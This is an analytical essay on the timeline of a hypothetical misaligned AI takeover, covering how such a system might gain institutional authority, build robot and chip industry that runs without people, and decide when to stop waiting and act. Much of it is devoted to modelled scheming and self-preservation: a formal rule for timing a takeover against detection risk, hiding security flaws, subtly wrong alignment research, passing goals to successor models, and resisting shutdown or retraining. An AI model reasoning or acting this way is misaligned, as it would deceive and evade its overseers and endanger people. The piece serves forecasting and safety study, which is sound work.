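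An AI has to plan ahead if the more capable system its research produces is to share its goals. Agent-4 has to design Agent-5 with that in mind, so it must plan at least as far as Agent-5's release and probably well beyond. An AI that could not pass on its goals would have a reason to hold back the research, since each improvement would bring its replacement closer.

The AI also can't count on people to keep supplying the chips. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on one class of model, Astra, for security reasons. The computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A company can slow one system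 within days, but slowing AI development overall is harder because people quickly find another use for idle chips.

### Why authority takes longer

An AI has authority when its decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Much of what a misaligned AI would try to control belongs to institutions with rules about handing it over.

Armies and ministries have to buy a system before they can depend on it. The US Defense Department starts preparing a year's budget about two years before it begins to spend the money, and new software usually needs a security approval before it can run on a government network. Laws determine who may sign a contract, order an arrest or fire a weapon, and courts expect a person to be responsible. Trust depends on a track record, which may take a long time to build however fast the AI thinks. An AI can show in a day that it handles ten thousand invoices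 reliably, but an electricity company has to wait until winter to see how it handles peak demand.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would be slow to decide anything, including whether to trust an AI. But officials with so little time would be tempted to let an AI decide for them, so faster technology could delay the transfer of authority to AI or hasten it.

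A hypothetical example shows which delays an AI could remove by itself. A defence ministry wants to let an AI direct its supply depots and proceeds one step at a time.

| Step | Usual time | With an AI doing the paperwork | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial at one depot | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Security approval | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Money from the next budget | 12 months | 12 months | 1 month |
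| Change in the law | 18 months | 15 months | 2 months |
| Total | 45 months | 34 months | 5 months |

The AI's speed saves eleven months, and ministers save forty months if they are frightened enough to move money between budgets and rush a law through parliament. Some delays remain even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason was a rule that it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

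### Months or decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly, because companies have to build products with new methods, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took about forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

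Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about fifty tools that make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also note that many people can use a technology without using it much. In a 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

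In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains the trust of its company, the cabinet and the military within about a year, so the two accounts differ by a factor of ten or more on how long this stage takes.

Companies adopted AI agents in 2026 much faster than factories adopted electricity. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Active users grew more than fivefold in six months, fastest among people who were not software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, but their data come from actual use rather than a survey.

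More than a tenth of users had at least three agents working at once at some point each week. Somebody who supervises several agents can't follow every step each of them takes, so some authority passes to the agents without a contract or a vote. That authority is limited because the person can still reject the results, and many results still fall short. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on their own organisation's routine work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using the standards they apply to people, and the leading models scored 65% on average. They also note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

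Governments and armed forces publish less about how they use AI, but the US military has tried to shorten its procedures for adopting it. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian personnel. A strategy memorandum the next month called for deploying the newest models within 30 days of public release. That schedule is much closer to the pace of *AI 2027* than to forty years.

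A defense department that gives its staff access to a chatbot has not given the chatbot command of weapons, and it can withdraw that access. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A misaligned system might spend a year becoming useful to an army and then be removed because of a dispute between its developer and a minister.

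The evidence best supports *AI 2027*'s timeline inside AI companies, where the people who build a system also decide how far to rely on it and need no outside approval. It also makes it plausible that an AI could quickly gain influence as an adviser, because an adviser needs only the trust of the person asking. But nothing in the 2026 data shows institutions handing over formal control of weapons, courts or power grids within months, and without an emergency, years seem more likely. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect seem too long for the spread of AI tools but may be about right for the most closely regulated decisions.

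### Earning authority or scheming for it

Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort from the delay because, they argue, an AI will have to handle less important decisions reliably long before anyone lets it make important ones. That would expose a system that is careless or misunderstands its instructions. A misaligned system that knows it is being tested could pass every stage by behaving well, so the tests would lengthen its takeover without necessarily preventing it. They would still give people more time to catch it, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

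An AI can gain whatever authority people already want to give it by performing well. It has to plan only when it wants something people would not ordinarily hand over, or wants it sooner. When Agent-5 plays on American commanders' fear of China to get its factories, it has to foresee how they will react and what they will approve several months later. Frightened officials skip steps that even a capable AI cannot skip on its own, so influencing what they fear could save the AI more time than any improvement in its work.

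If AI capability grows slowly, a system would have less need to hurry institutions or bypass them. Suppose a system takes ten years to become superintelligent, and institutions take eight years to come to depend on AI. If both processes start at the same time, people will already have given the system much of the authority it needs by the time it is superintelligent. If it instead becomes superintelligent in nine months, institutions will still be more than seven years from depending on AI, and the system will have to wait, persuade people to move faster, or find a way to do without their permission.

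## Building an industry that runs without people

An AI system with all the authority it wanted would still depend on people to generate its electricity and make its chips. If it killed those people, or they stopped working for it, it would have to take over their jobs before its machines wore out. This is why building up industry takes about two of the nearly three years in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and about four of the five years in Clymer's story.

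### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a test for self-sufficiency in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI. Suppose every human being suddenly dropped dead. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely. It would need:

- power stations and a grid, with robots to run and repair them
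- data centres, which also need constant repair
- new chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto them with lithography machines
- robots that can build and mend other robots
- new sources of energy and materials when the old ones run short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms

At first the AI systems could multiply without new hardware by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these efficiency gains to run out eventually. She also points out that an AI might be able to run a power station through robots but still lose power because nobody had built the robots.

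Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified a similar requirement in 2025 when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They thought it would be immensely hard but could not rule it out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described four things the AI would need. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that would cause it, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to be able to survive "without human maintainers", in the words of The Sociable's summary of the report.

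Vermeer does not estimate how long an AI would take to meet that last condition. His reason for including it is narrower than Cotra's. He expects some people to survive the first disaster, so the AI would have to keep working long enough to deal with them. An AI running on a ten-year stockpile might do that and later stop working for lack of chips. It would meet RAND's condition, as Vermeer explains it, but not Cotra's.

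Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that an AI would not need to hurry, because once humans had lost control it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is true only if the AI can replace its own hardware or keeps people around to do it.

### The arithmetic of doubling

When robots build more robots, the time needed to reach a given number is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Going from one million robots to one billion requires about ten doublings, which take ten years if the number doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month.

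That leaves out the time needed to build the first factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that this would take six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant could take six to ten months.

| Doubling time | Growth from a million to a billion | With first factories in 9 months | With first factories in 2 years |
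|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 19 months | 34 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 5¾ years | 7 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 10¾ years | 12 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 20¾ years | 22 years |

With very fast doubling, the first factories can take longer than everything that follows. With slow doubling they hardly matter.

A billion robots may be far more than an AI needs to survive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people keep the world's AI systems running. A robot that works around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so ten million good robots might replace fifty million people. Growing from one million robots to ten million takes just over three doublings, instead of the ten needed to reach a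 billion.

Wear, by contrast, would slow growth. If robots could double their number in a year but a third of the original robots wore out in that time, doubling would take about sixteen months, and growing from a million to a billion would take thirteen and a half years.

### Grounds for a doubling time of about a year

*AI 2027* argues that a robot economy cut off from the human one would double in about a year, and that trade with humans would make it faster still. The world economy doubles roughly every twenty years, and China's has sometimes doubled in under ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so the scenario suggests that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might reproduce itself about as quickly. It also cites the Second World War, when car plants switched to making planes and tanks. Superintelligences would similarly convert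 old factories to make robots, which would then build better factories.

Neither comparison quite fits. Making a tonne of cars is different from making a tonne of car factory, and a car plant doesn't make its own presses, steel or electricity. The wartime figures also measure single products. According to Denain and Rivière, growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, the latter a doubling every eight months. But the fighter plants could draw on the metal, power and workers of an economy that was growing far more slowly, whereas an AI without people would have to double the suppliers too.

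*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes the suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment they own. In his model, robots and chips replace the human workers and all output is reinvested. He then calculated how fast the whole economy could grow at most. It doubles about once a year, or in "well under two years" once he allows for construction delays. Doubling takes twenty months if half the output goes to other uses, and closer to two years without fossil fuels. The cost of robots barely affects the result, because robots and chips are a small share of everything the economy would have to make.

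This is the best support available for the figure in *AI 2027*, and it needs no new technology. But it starts slowly, because the world has few robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while the whole industrial stage in *AI 2027* takes about two years.

Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do one task in twenty. He argues that production could still grow twentyfold, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks would do the remaining one. But that economy would still stop without people, so the growth would not help an AI that planned to get rid of them.

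*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, gives a slower toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other things. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. The same paper estimates that a robot costing $100,000 could earn back its price in under six months. That return would make investors eager to pay for robots, but more money wouldn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

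Biology has examples of much shorter doubling times. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in under a week. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses the case for industry that doubles weekly. It divides the expansion into three phases: AI directs human labour, machines replicate by themselves, and machines build with atomic precision. Weekly doubling is much easier to imagine near the end of that sequence than at the beginning.

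The early doublings affect the length of a takeover most. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years, rather than the ten years they would take at a constant pace, and the first three account for more than half of that time. The total changes little if the machines eventually double every week rather than every month.

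### Robots today

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had been growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

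In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The world already makes four times that many if vacuum cleaners and drones count, so the total means little unless we know how many of the robots could do a maintenance worker's job. The growth rate for humanoids is not a reliable guide to that number, because output is still tiny and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

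If useful humanoids instead appear and demand explodes at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. *AI 2027* reaches 12 million a year two years earlier, if its robots are comparable machines. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so the scenario's two-year lead depends on changing those two conditions.

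Gearboxes are the scarcest part. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them to convert the fast, weak rotation of its motors into slow, strong movement at its joints. If humanoid makers bought the entire current output of the scarcest types, it would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise gearbox output ten- to thirtyfold, since factories don't need clean rooms to make them.

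This makes some faster estimates look doubtful. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that converted car plants might make around a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The calculation assumes that the car industry produces about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year, that a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, and that the converted plants work at half efficiency. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligence could reach that rate in about one year. But a billion humanoids would need some two thousand times the current supply of those gearboxes, and Todd mentioned a suggestion that their batteries would take ten times the world's lithium production. Without the car plants, Todd's figures imply that production starting at 10,000 robots a year and doubling annually would take seventeen years to reach a billion a year.

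Lee is much more sceptical than these writers. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. He notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but still haven't spread everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits.

Yet once a humanoid exists with a human's dexterity and durability, Lee expects it to take only ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion robots. Growing from 16,000 robots to 100 million in that time means doubling every nine and a half to nineteen months, which is close to Binder's range. Lee and those who expect an industrial explosion therefore disagree mostly about when a good enough robot will exist. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly lack good brains, which AI progress would supply, while Lee thinks they also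 lack good hands and wear out too fast.

### Power stations and chip plants

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the time to build new power stations and high-tech factories at one to three years, not counting permits. For power stations, the time depends heavily on the type. Solar farms can be built in about a year, but the last two nuclear reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, US, took over ten years each.

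Advanced chip plants are near the top of the range or beyond it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It had experienced engineers and could buy equipment from suppliers around the world. An AI without people would also have to make the equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands can currently build. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* identifies chip plants as the main difficulty, but gives a rough guess of around a year for the whole infrastructure, about a third of the time TSMC needed for one plant.

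Taking over existing plants would save the construction time, but somebody has to know how to run them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart production, because thousands of engineers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

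Cotra argues that AI systems will learn what chip engineers know on the job, because chip companies can't keep up with demand and will want to automate. She adds that very capable systems could also work it out by trial and error. Her first argument seems stronger to me, but it holds only if the engineers are still there while the AI learns.

### Which hardware would fail first

Electricity would fail first. Most gas-fired stations burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, coal stations typically hold a few weeks' supply, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough diesel for a few days. An AI that had equipped a few sites with solar panels and batteries could keep those sites running far longer.

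Robots would probably wear out next, because they have moving parts. Lee describes a robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears down. Todd assumes a working life of three years. One reader with factory automation experience objected that a car driven twenty hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles and probably wear out two engines and three transmissions. Broken robots are especially dangerous for an AI working without people, because it also needs robots to do the repairs.

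Chips last longer: AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI work for about five to seven years. If the stock of chips has been doubling every year, three-quarters of them are less than two years old. With a six-year life, those would still work four years after the last chip plant closed, and none would work after six. Clymer's AI, U3, takes about four years to rebuild after its attack, so it could just about manage on old chips. An AI could make the supply last longer by keeping some chips switched off as spares, but if Lee is right that restarting the plants takes decades, no plausible stockpile would be enough.

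### Building first or attacking first

An AI that builds its industry before moving against people can still use their help. In *AI 2027*, investors and workers speed up construction. Human engineers would still be available if a chip plant produced only scrap. The AI could also test whether it is self-sufficient. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would want to do this, because otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used.

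Building such an industry takes time, at least two years in *AI 2027* and probably more at Binder's pace, and it raises the chance of discovery. AI Impacts points out that people would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip plants than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. But they might not be alarmed by what they notice. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the factories, and investors are delighted with them.

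An AI that attacks first avoids the wait but then has to rebuild industry before its chips fail. Suppose the chips last six years and it needs ten million robots by then. If a million robots survive the attack, their number has to double about every twenty-two months, which is slower than Binder's estimate for an intact economy. If only 100,000 survive, it has to double every eleven months, with supply chains in ruins. The plan's feasibility can therefore depend on the stocks the AI captures, and if it has misjudged them, it can no longer turn to people for help.

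Forced labour could fill part of the gap. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people, because the work is scattered and someone has to be on site when, for example, a mine in Chile needs a repair that no robot can do. Clymer's 240 million survivors would be numerous enough, if they were in the right places and did as they were told. Cotra thinks the number needed might eventually fall to thousands, at which point a small group of coerced or willing helpers could keep an AI running.

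Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could securely control the world while still depending on humans for important physical work. In that case, building an industry that runs without people would add nothing to the time before the point of no return. The AI systems could build it after seizing power, though they would need it before they could safely do without people.

Some of the building could happen without the AI planning it. Cotra expects companies to automate chip-making and power for profit, with regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks delaying them by no more than a couple of years once the technology works. Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation, because a robot bolted to the floor can do 95% to 99% of a job cheaply if a person brings it the parts, and a company that can hire that person has little reason to pay for a machine to replace them. If he is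 right, commercial automation would shorten most of this stage but leave the last few per cent of the work to people, and only an AI that meant to manage without them would have much reason to automate the rest.

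## Why a misaligned system would wait, and when it would stop

An AI that could attempt a takeover today has a reason to wait if it expects to have more robots, chips or trust next year. But the longer it waits, the more chances its developers have to catch it, retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt at time *t* would succeed, and let *h* be the monthly risk that people detect, retrain or replace the system before it acts. If *h* is constant, the chance of lasting until time *t* is exp(−*ht*), and the system gets the best overall odds by choosing the *t* that maximises

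*p*(*t*) × exp(−*ht*)

This keeps rising, and the system keeps waiting, while *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*), the proportional growth rate of its chance of success, is greater than *h*. If the risk *h* is 2% a month, the system would wait another month to raise its chance from 10% to 11%, a proportional gain of 10%, but not to raise it from 80% to 81%, a gain of just over 1%. A system that followed this rule would usually act well before it was certain of winning.

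At a 2% monthly risk, a system has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 months. Waiting that long makes sense only if its chance of success grows at least 1.8-fold in the meantime. A system with a 60% chance of success today would lower its overall chance by waiting, even if success were certain after 30 months.

Suppose the chance of success after *t* months is *p*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/12). It starts at zero and reaches 63% after one year, 86% after two and 95% after three. The best time to act then depends on *h*. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *h* for a real system.

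| Monthly risk | Best time to act | Chance of lasting until then | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month 27 | 76% | 89% | 68% |
| 2% | Month 20 | 67% | 81% | 54% |
| 5% | Month 12 | 56% | 63% | 35% |
| 10% | Month 7 | 48% | 45% | 22% |

Tighter oversight raises *h*, which makes the attempt come earlier but also makes it weaker. The overall chance of a takeover falls by two-thirds between the top row and the bottom. Real oversight would probably also slow the growth of *p* by keeping the system away from the things it needs.

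A misaligned system has no reason to delay a takeover if its odds never improve. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system whose takeover always succeeds and always requires giving up the same amount of reward. The system acts at once or never, depending on that amount. If it values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period, it will give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove that risk. If those figures are 90% and 10%, it will give up less than four. A system that values each period's reward at half the previous period's never acts, even when that amount is zero and the risk of shutdown is 50%. Saklakov notes that delay could make sense if the odds improved or the amount given up fell over time, as they do in most of the covert scenarios.

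The growth rule can mislead when the odds improve in jumps. Suppose a system's chance of success will stay at 10% until a factory opens in 18 months, then jump to 60%. The system does better to wait, even though *p* isn't growing in the meantime. If its risk of not lasting is 2% a month, it has a 70% chance of reaching the opening, and so a 42% chance of success overall. Other AIs could cause a jump too. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares the situation to a coup, in which joining is worthwhile only if enough others join, so every system might behave well until a war or some other shock prompts them all to act at once.

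### What cuts a wait short

The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* gives much the same rule in words. The AI weighs how fast its chances of success improve against how fast its goal "decays" as developers keep training it. They might also drop the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a competitor having a better one or the board firing the chief executive. If those risks are high, the first serious attempt could come from a surprisingly weak system, perhaps one still below human level at many tasks.

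A known replacement date works as a deadline. If developers are certain to replace the system in the example after six months, it does best to act just before then, with a 39% chance of success instead of 81%. An AI that learns it will be shut down tomorrow has even less to lose. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts from the ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and explores what might happen if Agent-4 fought back while two competitors were only a month behind.

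Rivals can also lower *p* over time, which is why Clymer's U3 attacks so early. A late takeover may also be worth less, even if it succeeds. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, so many systems with different values might be competing for power that the model would get little or no share, so it would have less reason to spend those years pretending to be aligned.

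All this assumes that the AI times its attempt sensibly, and readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about whether it would. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity to be quite rational. Another replied that an AI could understand the world very well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because training might not have selected for that kind of reasoning. If so, some systems would try too early and others would wait too long. An early attempt might warn people if it failed in a way they could recognise.

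### What makes a long wait worthwhile

Trust lengthens the wait. As people come to rely on a system, they give it more authority, which raises *p*, and they probably check it less, which lowers *h*. The AIs in *AI 2027* are in roughly this position during their long wait, and they also place little value on speed.

The risk of a failed attempt would also make a misaligned system wait. Carlsmith notes that catching an AI in the act would help humans a great deal, because they could study it and show others that the danger was real. The system might therefore do nothing suspicious until it was extremely confident of getting away with it. In the 2% example, suppose a failed attempt would be as bad for the system as success would be good, while being quietly replaced would leave it with nothing. The best time to act then moves from month 20 to month 28. A roughly human-level system whose developers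 keep setting traps for it might never be confident enough to act.

Developers could accidentally train a system to wait. In Christiano's talk, a system that wants only to control its own computer for thirty seconds causes an early, local failure that people learn from. If they respond by training systems not to do that, the result may be a system that behaves well, or one that has learned to avoid half-measures and waits for a chance to do something too large for anyone to correct afterwards.

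An AI could also use the wait to raise its eventual chance of success. It might hide security flaws in its company's code for later use, or do alignment research that is subtly wrong. Carlsmith calls this early undermining. People could discover any of these acts, so early undermining also raises *h*.

### Goals that reach past the episode

The stopping rule applies only to a system that cares about what happens after the wait. Carlsmith imagines a case in which no takeover is possible for at least six months. A system that cares only about its reward within an episode shorter than that has no reason to start a takeover or help with one. It would report other AIs it caught plotting if doing so earned it more reward before the episode ended.

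The argument gets weaker as episodes get longer. Companies want AI that can run a project for months, and one way to get it is to train on tasks that long. An agent trained on nine-month projects could have a good reason to join a takeover in month seven.

The relevant episode may also differ from the one developers have in mind. Carlsmith defines it as the period over which training actually pushes the system to care about results. If engineers change the scores of past work months later, as a conscientious developer would on discovering that a system had cheated, a system trained this way may come to care about what happens to its score after the task is over. In the worst case, it would want some number in a database never to be edited, and would therefore have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely.

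A model that cares about something beyond the episode has a reason to scheme only if it cares about a long enough period. Carlsmith's example is a model with ten-minute episodes that wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year, so it isn't patient enough to scheme. If faster AI progress let it escape in four months, it would be patient enough with the same goal.

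*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which needs to stay switched on only until it has fetched the coffee. A system with a broader goal has reasons to survive and gather resources for much longer, and it may behave well throughout training so that nobody changes the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the reason to avoid shutdown from the goal itself. Being shut down after one year sets back any goal that takes two years of operation to achieve. By the same reasoning, the motive to avoid shutdown lasts only as long as the goal requires.

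The size of a system's goal matters as well as its timing. A system that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, gains very little from a small chance of ruling the world in three years. One that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept a very low chance of success, because a takeover could bring it roughly 10⁷⁰ of them. Most systems would presumably want several things, some of which they could get now. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set, so we can't infer that the agent will try to stay on unless we know what else it wants and how much.

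### Discounting

A system can care about the distant future and still prefer results soon. If a result loses 5% of its value for each month of delay, one 30 months away keeps about 21% of its value. If the system also faces a 2% risk of being caught each month, its chance of success would have to grow more than eightfold over the 30 months to justify the wait.

The stopping rule adds the discount rate to *h*. With a 2% risk and a 5% discount rate, the system in the earlier example would act in about month 9 instead of month 20, with a 54% chance of success. Moderate impatience therefore leads to earlier attempts that are less likely to succeed, but an extremely impatient system may never make an attempt, because it has no reason to prepare if it can't succeed soon.

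Several groups have tried to measure how patient language models are, mostly by asking them to choose between money now and more money later, but their results are inconsistent. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted future money more steeply than people do, but *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people.

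That second result uses a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward delayed by *D* days is worth 1/(1 + *kD*) of its full value. People average a *k* of about 0.013. If the formula held at 30 months, far beyond the delays in the questionnaire, a reward with that delay would be worth about 8% of its full value to people and between 20% and 40% to the models. So even these patient models might discount a takeover 30 months away about as heavily as in the 5% example, or somewhat less.

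How long a system would wait also depends on the shape of its discount curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and the paper concludes that these models give considerable weight to the future. But a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as a date approaches. Suppose a system with a *k* of 0.004 per day can act on a certain date with a 40% chance of success, or a year later with an 80% chance. Three years before the first date, it prefers the later attempt. When the first date arrives, it prefers to act at once, so it would abandon its plan to wait for better odds.

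Other tests give reason to doubt that models have a stable discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't consistently become more willing to wait when the delay was shorter or the extra payment larger. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) found that prompts could shift models' preferences between present and future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted these preferences in a small model by directly altering its internal activity.

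Frontier models were much better at a related skill, fitting a choice to a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, while the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. Some of the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed over longer periods.

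All of this is weak evidence about takeovers. A model's answers about dollars may be an attempt at sound financial advice, and nobody knows whether a system with its own aims would discount them at the same rate. The evidence does suggest that developers and forecasters can't assume a system will be patient, and that systems able to plan around a deadline already exist.

### Whether the goal would still be there

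If a system waits through months of retraining, the goal it was waiting to pursue may change. In the usual account, the system performs well in training so that training won't change its goals. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably. Training continues to adjust the whole network, and if any long-term goal would lead to the same good behaviour, nothing keeps the original goal from drifting.

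*Can the AI afford to wait* adds that a little drift might be acceptable in return for much better odds. But after each small change, a slightly different system judges the next one against its new goal. A series of changes that each seemed acceptable could end in a goal the original system would have fought to avoid.

Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it doesn't. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and loses the goal. According to the paper, she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time, because she was working towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

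Many readers on LessWrong objected that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows it won't get painted. A co-author replied, in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that the failure comes only after she no longer has the goal. The co-author agreed that AIs might protect their goals for other reasons, for example if developers build systems that judge the whole future by their current goals. The paper disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality alone *requires* any agent to keep its goals. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires have only a bias towards keeping them.

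The objectors seem right to me about long takeover plans. A system that behaves well for 30 months in order to take over at the end is already judging the future by its present goal, or it wouldn't bother. An agent like Marian might exist, and might be perfectly rational, but it would have no particular reason to carry out a long covert plan to the end.

Replacement is harder for an AI's goals to survive than retraining. Carlsmith considers a GPT-6 that cannot escape but expects that GPT-8 could. To benefit, GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's goals despite monitoring, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8. Each would have to secretly give its successor the goals it wanted, which its own developers had failed to do with it. Alternatively, similar training might give all three similar goals without any effort on their part. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points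 out that this is all but ruled out if each system cares specifically about *itself*, presumably because each would then want something different.

If the system in the earlier example were certain to be replaced after six months, it could act just before then, with a 39% chance of success, or leave the attempt to its successor, which could wait until month 20. At a 2% monthly risk, leaving it to the successor is better only if the successor has at least a 64% chance of sharing the system's goals. Any further replacement before month 20 would raise the required chance.

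A system that can't wait and would probably lose might prefer to bargain. In the same post, Redwood Research proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and cooperate. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option. In the bottom row of the table, the best available plan succeeds 22% of the time, so the system should accept any credible offer worth more to it than a 22% chance of a takeover. If it wants as many galaxies as it can get, no company can offer it enough. If most of what it wants is fairly modest, a small payment could be enough, but it would have to trust people to pay after they had just learned it was plotting against them.

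## Number of stages and chance of success

A system that waits for good odds still has to complete every stage of its plan. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. A plan with nine stages, each with a 90% chance of success, has about a 39% chance of succeeding. If each stage has a 99% chance, the plan has about a 91% chance.

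| Chance of success at each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 9 stages | 18 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
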